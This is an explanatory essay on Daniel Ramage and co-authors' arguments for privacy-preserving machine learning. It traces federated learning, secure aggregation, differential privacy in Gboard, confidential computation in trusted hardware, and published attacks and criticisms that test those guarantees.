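# Daniel Ramage's public arguments for privacy-preserving AI as a design principle

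## Ramage's role and what he means by privacy

Daniel Ramage is a research director at Google Research, according to the byline of its October 2026 blog post *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. He has been at Google since 2011 and works on federated learning and privacy technologies, according to Google Research's profile page *Daniel Ramage*. In 2019 he introduced himself to an audience as a research scientist and the lead of the federated learning team. He helped invent federated learning, and most of his public statements concern how a company can improve its software from what its users do without seeing what any individual user did.

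Federated learning is a way to train one shared model on data that sits on many people's devices, whereas ordinary machine learning first gathers the data in a datacenter. McMahan and Ramage (2017) explained the method for general readers in *Federated Learning*. A phone downloads the current model and trains it on data the phone already holds. It then sends Google's server only the model update, which is the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server averages the updates from many phones to produce the next version of the model, and the cycle repeats. Phones take part only when they are idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi. Google was then testing the method in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones, where each phone kept a record of which search suggestions its owner clicked and trained on that record. McMahan and Ramage wrote that federated learning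 does not suit every problem, because learning to tell dog breeds apart requires carefully labelled examples, and the data for training Gmail's spam filter is already on Google's servers.

Ramage has returned to the subject every year or two since. In 2019, he and Emily Glanz, a software engineer on the same team, explained the method to programmers at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. *Federated Analytics* (Ramage and Mazzocchi, 2020) extended it from training models to counting. The example was Now Playing, a feature of Google's Pixel phones that names the song playing in the room. Engineers wanted to know which songs in its database the phones recognized most often, and they got totals from several hundred phones at a time without learning what any one phone had heard. *Federated learning and privacy* (Bonawitz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2022), which lists Ramage as the last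 of four authors, set out the principles at article length. It first appeared in the magazine *ACM Queue* in November 2021.

From 2024 the emphasis moved to the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Hubert Eichner, Ramage and others) proposed a server design that outsiders could check. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field and redefined it around privacy principles. Two blog posts in 2025 reported uses of the new design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for training models, which a post of the same name announced in October 2026.

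| Date | Statement | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Blog post, McMahan and Ramage | Training without collecting the raw data |
| 2019 | Google I/O talk, Glanz and Ramage | A definition of privacy and four principles |
| May 2020 | Blog post, Ramage and Mazzocchi | The same approach for statistics |
| November 2021 | *ACM Queue* article, Bonawitz and colleagues | Consent, and a line between handling data and releasing results |
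| 2024 | Papers by Eichner, Ramage and others and by Daly and colleagues | Checks by outsiders |
| March and October 2025 | Two Google Research blog posts | Statistics from servers that outsiders can check |
| October 2026 | Blog post by Katharine Daly and Ramage, with the paper by Daly and colleagues | Model training on such servers |

It is hard to say how much of this is Ramage's own thinking. The transcript of the 2019 talk labels its speakers, so some sentences are certainly his. Nearly everything else is co-authored, and it describes Google's products or appears on Google's site. The team also shared its phrasing. Kairouz, McMahan and Bonawitz (2021), *Privacy and Federated Learning*, a set of tutorial slides, used the 2019 principles almost word for word, and Ramage was not among the presenters. One workshop talk, Ramage (2017), *Federated learning for model training on decentralized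 data*, carries his name alone, but the conference's page gives little beyond the title. A web search turns up no solo interviews. His profile also lists a 2026 workshop report on social norms for AI agents, which had dozens of contributors. Eugene Bagdasarian and Marco Gruteser wrote the Google Research post that presented it, *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*. The argument is therefore best credited to Ramage and co-authors. They are also assessing their employer's technology, so their accounts of how well it works should be read with that in mind.

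### The definition of 2019

Ramage explained what he means by privacy most plainly in the I/O talk, where he called it an "aspiration" that "app developers, centralized servers, and models themselves learn common patterns only". For instance, it is a common pattern that someone who has typed the letters H and I is much more likely to want "hi" than "hieroglyphic", but what a particular person wrote after "hi" is not a common pattern. In Google AI's comic *Building better products with on-device data and privacy by default*, which the speakers recommended to their audience, a group of interns summarizes the idea as learning "from everyone without learning about any one".

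The definition covers three risks: a developer could read personal information, a server could store it, and a finished model could contain it and reproduce it for anyone who uses the model. Because of the third risk, keeping the raw data on phones is not enough to protect privacy.

The definition also depends on what each party learns, not on where the data is. The 2019 talk combined the two, since its stated goal was to do machine learning without centralizing data. The 2026 system separates them, because phones upload their training data in encrypted form, though Ramage and his co-authors still call it federated learning. A gap in the definition is that it doesn't limit which common patterns a company may look for. Without violating it, a keyboard maker could count how many of its users type the names of antidepressants. Whether the company should do so depends on its purpose and on what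 its users have agreed to, and the 2019 definition mentions neither.

Glanz illustrated the idea with a question about the weather. Suppose each phone records the highest temperature it was exposed to that day, and an engineer wants to know what fraction of users experienced more than 70°F. The engineer gives the server the threshold, and the server sends it to some of the phones available at that moment. Each phone compares its own reading with 70 and returns a 1 if the reading is higher and a 0 if it is not. The server then averages the ones and zeros, which gives the fraction the engineer asked for.

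Ramage gave rough figures for the scale of such a system: of a billion phones perhaps 10 million are available at any time, the server selects about 1,000 for a round, and 50 or so drop out. If 570 of the remaining 950 return a 1, the engineer sees 0.6. For a random sample of that size the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and ten such rounds with fresh phones would bring it down to about 0.5, so it pays to repeat the question, as Glanz said the server would. (The sample is not quite random. Phones join only while idle and charging, and Ramage pointed out that night-shift workers plug theirs in at different hours from everyone else.)

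This small case shows most of the talk's four principles. *Only in aggregate* means the engineer receives the 0.6 and never any single phone's answer. *Ephemeral reports* means the server throws away the 950 answers once it has averaged them. *Focused collection* means a phone sends only what the question needs, here one digit, and keeps the temperature and everything else it has recorded. Ramage illustrated focused collection with a word count. A phone runs a small program that counts "hello" and "world", reports 18 and 0, and sends nothing else about what its owner typed. To count other words, an engineer has to run a new computation.

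The remaining principle is *not memorizing individuals' data*. A single average gives little scope for memorizing, although someone who already knew 949 of the answers could find the last one by subtraction, but a trained model gives much more. Gboard's engineers had trained a model on phones to generate words that people type but the keyboard does not know, then generated millions of samples from it in the datacenter to find those words. Ramage warned that such a model might also generate a credit card number that one person had typed. As precautions, the team aggregated over many users and left out words containing a sequence of digits. These filters are sensible, but they catch only what somebody thought of in advance. Ramage presented differential privacy as the stronger remedy, which Google was working to bring into production. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data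 can change the probability of any released result.

### What the later list added

By 2021, Kairouz and colleagues had regrouped the principles in their slides under three headings: why anyone uses the data, what they compute from it, and how and where the computation happens. In the *ACM Queue* article, which has the same structure, Bonawitz and colleagues name three components of privacy: transparency and consent, data minimization, and the anonymization of released aggregates. Data minimization means that each party in the system can see only the personal information the task needs, and it includes focused collection and ephemeral reports. Anonymization means that the released result contains nothing unique to one person, a more exact version of the earlier rule against memorizing.

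The two can fail separately. A server could delete every report on time and still produce a model that outputs a credit card number. It could also keep a copy of everything while training a perfectly anonymous model. The 2019 list did not separate these problems.

The article treats consent as one of the foundations of privacy, but in the talk Ramage mentioned permission only when listing how phones differ from computers in a datacenter, one difference being that phones take part only if their owners allow it.

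Daly and colleagues list four principles. They widen consent into transparency, auditability and control, keep minimization and anonymization, and add that privacy claims should be verifiable, ideally by users, external auditors and the company that runs the servers. They credit the whole list to the 2021 article, and do so again in 2026. That is a little generous, because Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, took only three principles from the article and left external verification to a closing section on future possibilities. The 2021 article does argue that strong privacy technology makes a company's privacy statements easier to verify, but verifiability seems to have become a separate principle only between 2023 and 2024.

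| Principle in the 2024 list | Counterpart in the 2019 talk | Applied to the temperature question |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and control | None on the list | The owner can find out that the phone answers such questions, and can refuse |
| Data minimization | Focused collection, ephemeral reports, only in aggregate | One digit leaves the phone, and the server discards it after averaging |
| Anonymization | Not memorizing individuals' data | No single phone noticeably shifts the published fraction |
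| Verifiability | None | An outsider can confirm that the server really does discard the digits |

Verifiability is the most consequential of the additions, because a company can follow all the other principles without anyone outside it being able to know. It was also the slowest to arrive in practice. When Daly and colleagues compared federated learning in 2017–2020 with federated learning in 2021–2024, they recorded progress on the other principles but none on this one. Outsiders could read whatever code companies had published and could, with difficulty, establish which code was running on a phone, but they had to trust companies about what ran on the server.

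### Privacy as a property of the system

A company could instead merely promise to follow any of these principles. It could collect every phone's temperature, with the time and place, and promise to look only at averages. If it kept its word, the engineer would see the same 0.6. But the full records would still be on its servers, and they could be misused if the company changed its policy or if a burglar or a court order gave someone else access. If each phone sent only a digit, those records would not exist. Ramage and his co-authors are therefore making an argument about design. They hold that the protection should come from how the system is built, so that it does not depend on the good conduct of whoever runs it. Bonawitz and colleagues write of uses of data that are "ruled out by design".

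By that standard, the 2019 principles differ a good deal. Focused collection requires the least trust in the server, because nobody there can misuse data the phone never sent, while ephemeral reports require the most. In the basic version of the temperature example, the server receives each phone's answer, and the phone could not detect it if somebody altered the server to keep those answers. In the talk, Glanz asked whether the team could make the server unable to inspect individual reports. Her answer was secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server see the sum of many messages but no single message, and she described it as an optional extension. The talk accordingly lists the principles separately from the technologies that put them into effect, and a principle without its technology still depends on the server's operator keeping a promise.

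Gboard in 2023 was somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues report that Google's federated learning service did not log individual model updates or give anyone access to them, and that access lists, approval by more than one person and code review enforced this. These controls constrain Google's engineers, but people typing on the keyboard can't inspect them and have to take Google's word for them.

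Ramage and co-authors do not think that design alone is enough to protect privacy. Bonawitz and colleagues write that privacy technology cannot replace transparency and consent. They also set aside relationships such as those with a bank or a healthcare provider, which has to see people's records and be trusted to use them properly. They leave the choice of protections to the teams that make each product, in consultation with privacy, policy and legal experts. Privacy therefore still depends on the company's conduct, but at an earlier point, when somebody there decides which safeguards to build and which to leave switched off. Two systems that use federated learning can protect their users very unequally, and Daly and colleagues concede that the name alone has never been enough to tell what privacy a system provides.

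## Learning on the device, with a formal limit on what is revealed

The privacy of a federated system depends largely on what happens to the model update, because the phone sends that update instead of the person's data.

### One round of training

Ramage was one of five authors of the paper that set out the basic procedure, federated averaging: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Once it has the current model, each phone in the round divides its own data into small batches. For every batch it measures how badly the model predicts the data, works out which way to move each parameter to do better, and takes a small step that way. A keyboard needs nobody to label the examples, since the word the user typed next is the right answer. When the phones have finished, the server combines their models and gives more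 weight to phones with more data:

w(new) = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (n_K/n)·w_K

Here w₁ is the model after training on the first phone, n₁ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total for all K phones in the round. Suppose one phone has 300 examples and the other has 100, and a parameter ends up at 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The new value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. Phones can also send only their changes to the model, because averaging the changes gives the same result. The server then discards the updates and begins again with other phones.

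It was not obvious that this would work. McMahan, Ramage and the others trained two small networks to recognize handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was useless when the networks started from different random values, but it did much better than either network alone when they started from the same values. This helps explain why averaging works when every phone in a round starts from the same model. Taking many training steps on the phone before sending an update also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters because phones upload slowly.

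The raw text stays on the device, but the update sent to the server still depends on it. A footnote in the 2016 paper describes a simple model whose update reveals exactly which words a person has typed, and the main text says that "some trust of the server" is still necessary.

### Hiding single updates in a sum

Secure aggregation reduces the need for that trust. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often people type "hello", and one phone has counted 18 while another has counted 4. The phones generate two masks that cancel out, +1000 and −1000, and each adds one to its count. The server receives 1018 and −996 and can work out only the total, 22. Real masks are random numbers from a fixed range, and the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a masked number could stand for any count. The full protocol also handles phones that drop out halfway, which would otherwise leave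 uncancelled masks in the sum. For a model update, the phone rounds each parameter change to a whole number, then masks it the same way.

The sum protects a phone only if it includes enough other real phones. A server that invents 999 phones and adds one real one can work out the real phone's count. Daly and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a robust defence against this at scale was still an open problem. The guarantee also assumes that the server correctly carries out the key exchange that the phones use to set up their masks. Specialists call such a server "honest but curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but may study everything it receives.

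Secure aggregation spread slowly through Gboard, partly because it slows training. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu and Zhang (2024) counted more than thirty Gboard language models with formal privacy guarantees, but named only two that also used secure aggregation, the next-word models for Spanish in Spain and English in the United States. For models trained without it, the main barrier between Google's staff and individual updates was the company's internal access controls.

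### Limiting what the finished model reveals

Differential privacy is meant to stop the finished model from memorizing what somebody typed, which secure aggregation does not do. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) added it to federated averaging in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* by making two main changes. Each phone clips its update, which means that if the update, treated as a vector, is longer than a set limit, the phone shrinks it to that length. The server then adds random noise in proportion to the limit.

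In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set the limit at 5 for one British English model and added noise seven times as large to a sum over at least 6,500 phones. A single phone could therefore move the sum by no more than 5, while the noise typically moved every parameter by about 35. The model can still learn a habit that thousands of people share, because the habit's effect adds up round after round, while the algorithm arranges the noise so that much of it cancels between rounds.

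The guarantee has an exact form. Let M be the training procedure, and let d and d′ be two sets of training data that differ only in that one of them includes everything from a certain person and the other includes nothing from that person. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

One person's participation can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from an allowance δ, which Gboard's engineers set at one in ten billion. McMahan and colleagues chose to protect a person's whole history rather than single examples because people may type the same sensitive phrase many times.

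If ε is 1, the factor is e, or about 2.7. Suppose an observer initially thinks it 50% likely that a particular person's data was in the training set, which is odds of 1 to 1. If δ is ignored, studying the finished model can raise those odds to at most about 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%. This limit holds whatever else the observer knows, because the initial 50% already takes that knowledge into account.

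The main drawback of the privacy guarantee is the extra computation it requires. On a public dataset with 763,430 users, an ordinary model trained with 100 users per round predicted the next word with 17.5% accuracy. Matching that accuracy with ε = 4.6 took 5,000 users per round and about 60 times as much computation. The researchers calculated that the same training with 100 million users would lower ε to 1.2, a stronger guarantee. Strong guarantees are therefore easiest for companies that already have very large numbers of users.

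### The evidence from Gboard

In the 2019 talk, Ramage compared two copies of a new next-word model. Engineers had trained one in the datacenter, on the best substitute data available there, and the other on phones. Both beat Gboard's older model. The copy trained on phones did slightly better, and Ramage said this was because data on phones better represents what people actually type. That copy took about a week to train instead of a day or two. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), which Ramage co-wrote, also reports that the federated next-word model outperformed one trained in the traditional way.

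Ramage said that accuracy improved by 25% in relative terms and that users clicked the suggestions about 10% more. The baseline appears to be Gboard's older model. If so, the figures combine the effects of a better network and better data, and most of the gain may have come from the network.

None of these early models had a formal guarantee. The 2017 proof assumed that the server picks phones at random, but real phones connect when their owners plug them in. A newer algorithm, DP-FTRL, doesn't need that assumption and instead limits how often each phone takes part. Google used it to train a next-word model for Spanish in Spain, which it announced in February 2022. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round, and no phone took part more than once in 24 hours. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), McMahan and Thakurta wrote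 that they believed it was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal differential privacy guarantee.

The guarantees cost users little. In live tests by Xu and colleagues, a US English model with differential privacy was 0.11% more accurate than its predecessor without it, though people picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. A German model was 12.5% more accurate than the one it replaced, which was not a neural network at all. By February 2024 the thirty-plus models had values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69. (Private training at Gboard has continued since then, and Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* covers both small and large models.)

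| Gboard next-word model | ε | Largest change in the probability of a result | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil | 0.994 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| Spanish in Spain, after improvements | 3.42 | 31 times | 97% |
| Spanish in Spain, first version | 8.9 | 7,300 times | 99.99% |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 13.69 | 880,000 times | 99.9999% |

The difference between Brazil and Portugal is largely due to the number of phones available. In Brazil, more than 12,000 phones joined each round, and none took part more than twice during training. Portugal had an estimated 830,000 eligible phones, so the same phones had to take part up to eight times.

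At 13.69, the guarantee is nearly worthless for a yes-or-no question such as whether a certain phone took part, but it is more useful for secrets that are hard to guess. Suppose a model trained without a woman's phone would have a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing her credit card number. If her phone takes part, that chance becomes at most about 880,000 times as high, or less than one in a million. So even this weak limit protects against the kind of memorization Ramage warned about in 2019.

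Xu and Zhang describe an ε of 10 as reasonable and an ε of 1 as strong, so the Portuguese model is slightly outside the reasonable range. They add that, according to research on privacy audits, such models may leak less than the worst case allows. That is plausible, but an audit can try only the attacks its designers know about. The guarantee applies to each device, so somebody with two phones gets less protection. It doesn't count the modest privacy loss from trial runs to tune the settings. It also covers only one model at a time, so a phone that helps to train several models reveals more in total.

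### When the server is the attacker

In these models the server adds the noise after it receives the updates. The limit therefore protects people from anyone who examines the finished model, but not from the server.

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that a server could recover what a person typed from the model updates their phone sent. They did not intercept real users' updates, but extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app and trained it on four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages. Training raises the model's score for the words a person typed and lowers it for the rest of the dictionary, so the direction of each change reveals which words were typed. To recover the order, they had the updated model build sentences from those words and kept the sentences whose probability had risen most relative to the old model. Word recovery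 worked about as well on 256 sentences as on 16. Adding noise on the phone protected the text only when there was enough noise to spoil the model.

Secure aggregation would block this attack if the server's operator ran it honestly. Suliman and Leith reply that if users have to trust the server anyway, federated learning is redundant. That goes too far, because an honest company may still have a nosy employee or suffer a break-in, and keeping individual updates unreadable helps in either case.

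A server that breaks the rules can recover more data. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, altered the shared model before sending it out, so that many of its artificial neurons would respond to only one example in a batch. Each such neuron's part of the update then contains a copy of that example. From batches of 100, they recovered more than half of the photographs exactly and about 65% of the film reviews, compared with about 25% of the reviews when the server didn't alter the model. Averaging over 20 batches cut recovery of handwritten digit images from 54% to 2%. But a dishonest server can read the updates before it averages them or adds any noise.

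Secure aggregation does not necessarily stop this attack either. The server can send the target one model and everyone else another that is designed to produce updates of zero, so that the sum is the target's update alone. Boenisch and colleagues tested image and text classifiers, not Gboard, so their percentages do not apply to the keyboard. The weakness they exploited is more general, because a phone cannot reliably tell an altered model from an unaltered one. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *The Federation Strikes Back* and concluded that updates reveal private data in a wide variety of settings.

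Ramage and his co-authors accept this. In 2024 Daly and colleagues cited the attack by Boenisch and colleagues and wrote that a dishonest or compromised service provider could infer private details from updates it has not yet aggregated. Each phone could add a little of the noise itself before secure aggregation, but the best noise-adding methods are hard to run across many separate phones, and models trained that way still performed worse. Gboard's strongest guarantees therefore depended on users trusting a server, the problem Ramage and his co-authors hoped to solve with secure hardware.

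### Evans's objection

David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, raised an objection that would apply even if all these techniques worked perfectly. He presented it at Google's own 2019 workshop on federated learning and published it as *Google Federated Privacy 2019* (2019). Evans distinguished between privacy as the protection of a company's data from outsiders and privacy as a human right and a value for society. He borrowed a comparison from the essayist Maciej Cegłowski, who likened the big technology companies to a dragon that guards its gold very well but whose appetite is the problem. Evans warned that companies could use privacy techniques to justify collecting more data, or to delay and confuse regulators. He noted that Google's chief executive had recently praised federated learning in a newspaper article, just before discussing privacy regulation.

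Federated learning does not change the rest of Google's data collection. Zhang and colleagues report that Gboard's federated learning service discards IP addresses before aggregation and checks phones with a token that contains no device identifier. But according to Suliman and Leith, most of the other usage data Android phones send to Google carries an identifier that the company can link to the user's account.

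The Gboard results give Evans's point some further support. The federated model did better because it learned from what people typed, while the datacenter model had only substitute data. In the same talk, Ramage recommended federated learning for data too sensitive or too large to upload. This lets a company learn from data it might otherwise have left alone, even though it sees less of each person. Under the 2019 definition, that is not a loss of privacy, because the company learns only common patterns. Evans would still consider it a loss, because he holds that collecting more data does harm even when nobody can infer anything sensitive about an individual.

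About 40 Google employees and 40 academics heard the talk, and Evans found the reactions encouraging. He got the impression that much of Google's privacy work is meant to expose sensitive data to less code and fewer people inside the company. He thought this made sense, but only for privacy in the narrower sense. He also observed that, by the standards of academic cryptographers, anyone who relies on Google's hardware or operating system has already trusted the company with everything on the device.

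## Servers that outsiders can check, and the move to generative AI

By 2024, training on phones had run into two limits. First, phones lacked the memory, processing power and bandwidth to train large models. Daly and colleagues put the practical maximum at 10 to 20 million parameters, while the best-known language models had hundreds of billions. Training only a small part of a large model would help, but they expected models with billions of parameters to stay out of reach. Second, Gboard's strongest privacy guarantees depended on a server adding noise as promised, and nobody outside Google could check that it did.

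Daly and colleagues began their answer with a new definition. Under the older one, from Google's 2019 workshop, participants keep their raw data where it is and send only focused updates. The 2024 definition drops this rule and instead requires a complete system to give participants control over their data, which programs may process it and how anonymous the results must be. They describe this as putting "privacy principles over computation placement".

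The new definition of federated learning is stricter than the old one in one way. It would exclude a system from 2017 in which the phone keeps its raw data but the server can read every model update, which the old wording allowed. The change can still look suspicious, because federated learning had become known as the method that keeps data on the phone, and its inventors were now keeping the name while giving up that feature.

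The technical design came six months before the definition. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, proposed moving the server's sensitive work into protected hardware. Their plan for federated learning still had phones compute the model updates and left training on the server as a future application. Daly and colleagues then sketched a system in which phones upload encrypted data and the server does all the training, and Google had built that system by 2026.

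### How the server handles a transcript

Recorder is an app on Google's Pixel phones that records speech, transcribes it and summarizes it with generative AI. Its developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as whether they mostly record notes to themselves or business meetings. Simple counting cannot answer that, because the transcripts have to be read and sorted first. A company would ordinarily copy them to its servers to do this. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) described an alternative, and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gave the technical details.

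The alternative relies on trusted execution environments, or TEEs. A TEE is a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which code is running inside. With a TEE, people don't have to take the operator's word for what the server does, but they do have to trust the chip's maker, which for Recorder is AMD.

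Tandon, in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a talk by a Google engineer, used the example of a voice note. The speaker wants to remember to call an insurance office and mentions a client's name, policy number and home address. If the phone's owner has turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone", the transcript may go through these steps:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from the key management service, a program that itself runs in TEEs. It also receives an access policy, the list of programs allowed to process the upload. The phone checks the service's attestation, and checks that both the service's code and the policy appear in a public log designed to reveal tampering.
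2. The phone encrypts the transcript, ties the policy to it and uploads both to ordinary storage. Google now holds a file that it cannot open.
3. Later, a processing program starts in another TEE and asks for the decryption key. The key management service compares the program's attestation with the policy and refuses any program that the policy does not name.
4. Inside the TEE, Gemma 3 4B, an open Google language model with four billion parameters, reads the transcript and reduces it to a topic, here "Reminder".
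5. The processing code adds up the topics from many transcripts and adds random noise to the totals. Only the noisy totals leave the TEE. Tandon's example also has an "Alien encounter" topic, which the system does not release.

The public log stops Google from showing one person a lax policy and everybody else a strict one. It does not guarantee that the policy is good, so someone has to read the log to check. Eichner and colleagues write that if the policy's author is careless or malicious, the protection may be inadequate, but users and auditors will be able to detect this.

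The key management service also records how often each upload has contributed to a result, because an analyst who could repeat the same count many times could average out the noise. It keeps this record alongside the decryption keys in the memory of several TEEs. Anyone who restarted the whole service to erase the record would also destroy the keys, making the transcripts unreadable.

### Why the question put to the model does not matter

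Recorder's developers can change Gemma's instructions as often as they like. Suppose a malicious analyst tells Gemma to output "yes" if a transcript contains the client's policy number and "no" otherwise. The true count of "yes" outputs is 1 if the voice note is in the batch and 0 if it isn't. But with ε = 1, and ignoring δ, the published totals can change the odds that the note was there by a factor of at most about 2.7, so they can raise a 50% suspicion to at most 73%.

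The limit comes from the counting step, which restricts how much one transcript can change the totals and adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. The guarantee doesn't depend on how Gemma arrived at its answer, so it holds even if the model is wrong, biased or given hostile instructions.

This argument requires the model to treat each transcript separately. Eichner and colleagues explain that a program that read 1,000 people's data together could return 1,000 answers about the same person, and that noise meant to hide one answer would not hide them all. The system therefore runs Gemma on one upload at a time and resets the model's internal state after each.

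It is also somewhat unclear whether the figure of 1 applies to each user or to each upload. Lagzdin and Ramage call it a user-level guarantee, but Cheu and colleagues write that the system counts each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period the guarantee covers. If a phone sent three transcripts separately, the factors could multiply to about 20. Cheu and colleagues planned to let the server group uploads by user, which would remove the problem.

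### New words and keyboard models

Google first used the design in Gboard, to find words that people type but that are missing from the keyboard's vocabulary. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) reported that it found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. The previous method took weeks and often found nothing new in languages with few users, which was a serious drawback because Gboard supports more than 900 languages.

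In the previous method, each phone added noise to its own answer, and the combined noise hid the rarer words. The new system adds noise once, to the totals. It then discards every word whose noisy count falls below a threshold, so a word only one family uses should not appear in the results.

Van Overveldt and Ramage also compare the privacy guarantees. The old method had ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that looked at individual answers, and the new one has ε = ln 3 per phone per week. Again leaving δ aside, participation can multiply an observer's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 22,000 for a day under the old method and 3 for a week under the new one. A 50% suspicion could rise to 99.995% under the old limit and to 75% under the new one.

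The comparison is fair, but the two numbers depend on different assumptions. The old limit was weak, but it held even if everything on the server failed, because the phone had already added noise to the words before sending them. The new limit holds only if the TEE works. If it fails, an attacker could read the words as the phone sent them.

Model training followed in 2026. Phones upload encrypted training examples once, and a program in TEEs then runs all the rounds of training. Google Research compared this with the older system for a Japanese model. The older system ran for 38 days, with 35.5 million phones available. Only 8.5 million contributed, while 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million started but could not finish, for instance because somebody unplugged the phone. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Uploading once should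 also reduce the bias towards phones that are available often or at unusual hours, because an upload takes much less time than a round of training.

An English model shows the effect on privacy. Google Research states the privacy budget as ρ, from a variant of differential privacy called zCDP, and reports a fall from 0.641 to 0.215. A standard formula converts ρ to the more familiar ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

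With δ at one in ten billion, as in Gboard's earlier models, ln(1/δ) is about 23. The old model's ε is then 0.641 + 2√(0.641 × 23) ≈ 8.3, and the new model's is 0.215 + 2√(0.215 × 23) ≈ 4.7. (The formula slightly overstates ε, giving 15 for the earlier Gboard model with the weakest guarantee, which Google lists at 13.69.) Cutting ρ to a third therefore reduces ε only to a little more than half. The largest change in the odds falls from a factor of about 4,000 to about 100. This is a real improvement, though a factor of 100 can still turn a 50% suspicion into 99%.

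Most of the gain comes from better scheduling. The old system had to use whichever phones were available, and the same phone could take part up to eight times over 5,000 rounds. The new one had already collected 11.8 million uploads before it started. At 6,500 per round, they last about 1,800 rounds, so no upload had to be used more than three times in 5,000 rounds. Because each person's data then has less influence on the model, less noise is needed to hide it.

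Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed at the same speed and corrected the keyboard's suggestions about as often as before. Google therefore saw the benefits as stronger privacy and faster training.

| Use | What the phone uploads, encrypted | What leaves the TEEs | Privacy limit | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
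| Word discovery | Words the keyboard does not know | Common new words and rough counts | ε = ln 3 per phone per week | 75% |
| Recorder | Transcripts | Noisy totals for each topic | ε = 1 | 73% |
| Gboard training (English) | Training examples | A language model | ρ = 0.215, or ε ≈ 4.7 | 99% |

### Whether this is still data minimization

In the 2019 temperature example, a phone sent a single digit. Recorder now sends a whole transcript, and Gboard sends the data that phones previously used to compute their own updates. Ramage and his co-authors still call this data minimization because, as Daly and colleagues put it, information about a single device is "never visible to the service provider". They argue that encryption and TEEs now ensure this, instead of keeping the computation on the phone. They define minimization by what each party can see, so sending a file that Google cannot open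 is consistent with it.

By that definition they are right, provided the encryption and the TEEs work. But devices now send the text itself, so if the protection fails, an attacker gets that text instead of a model update.

This is probably a good trade for Gboard. Suliman and Leith had shown that updates can reveal what a person typed, and for most of Gboard's earlier models only internal rules kept Google's staff from reading those updates. The new design makes exposure much less likely, though somewhat worse if it happens. Recorder is a harder case. Its system is plainly better than the one Lagzdin and Ramage compare it with, which collects readable transcripts on a central server, but it adds a risk compared with not analyzing the transcripts at all.

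The data also stays on the server longer. The old system averaged updates immediately and discarded them, while the new one stores encrypted uploads until their keys expire, after 30 days in Google Research's example. Outsiders cannot verify the expiry because a TEE has no reliable clock and gets the time from the operator, who could supply a false time to keep old keys from expiring. However, phones won't upload new data if the service's clock is too far off.

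### How far to trust the hardware

In each of these announcements, Ramage and his co-authors warn about the weaknesses of current TEEs. One weakness is the side channel. A machine's operator may be unable to read a program's protected memory but can still observe how long the program runs and which parts of memory it uses. In *SNPeek*, Zhang, Cheu and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google and the German information security center CISPA, measured how much such traces reveal on AMD's chips. The programs they tested included Google's open-source code for counting frequent items, the type of computation behind word discovery. This code was vulnerable because the steps it carried out depended on the data. They also tested defenses, such as making a program's memory use look the same whatever data it handles, and informed the maintainers, who were already working on stronger protection.

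Side channels also weaken the mathematical guarantee, because ε = 1 covers only the published totals. An operator who also observes the program's timing gains information outside that guarantee. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet protect against such leaks. The summary of *SNPeek* on Google's own site calls machines of this type "not a privacy panacea". *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a study of Intel's version, notes that most deployments exclude side channels from their threat models.

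Physical attacks are a more awkward problem for Google's argument. In 2025 researchers published three, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which all involve attaching a device between a server's processor and its memory. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, but according to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail also works against the latest products from Intel and AMD. AMD confirms the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no fix, because it never designed this protection to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

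Most customers of a cloud company can tolerate that gap, since an attacker would first have to get into the data center. But here the TEE is supposed to protect people from the service provider, Google, which owns the data centers. In 2024, Eichner and colleagues set physical attacks aside partly because they require "a very high degree of sophistication". The equipment for TEE.fail cost its inventors under $1,000 to build, which makes that reason look weaker.

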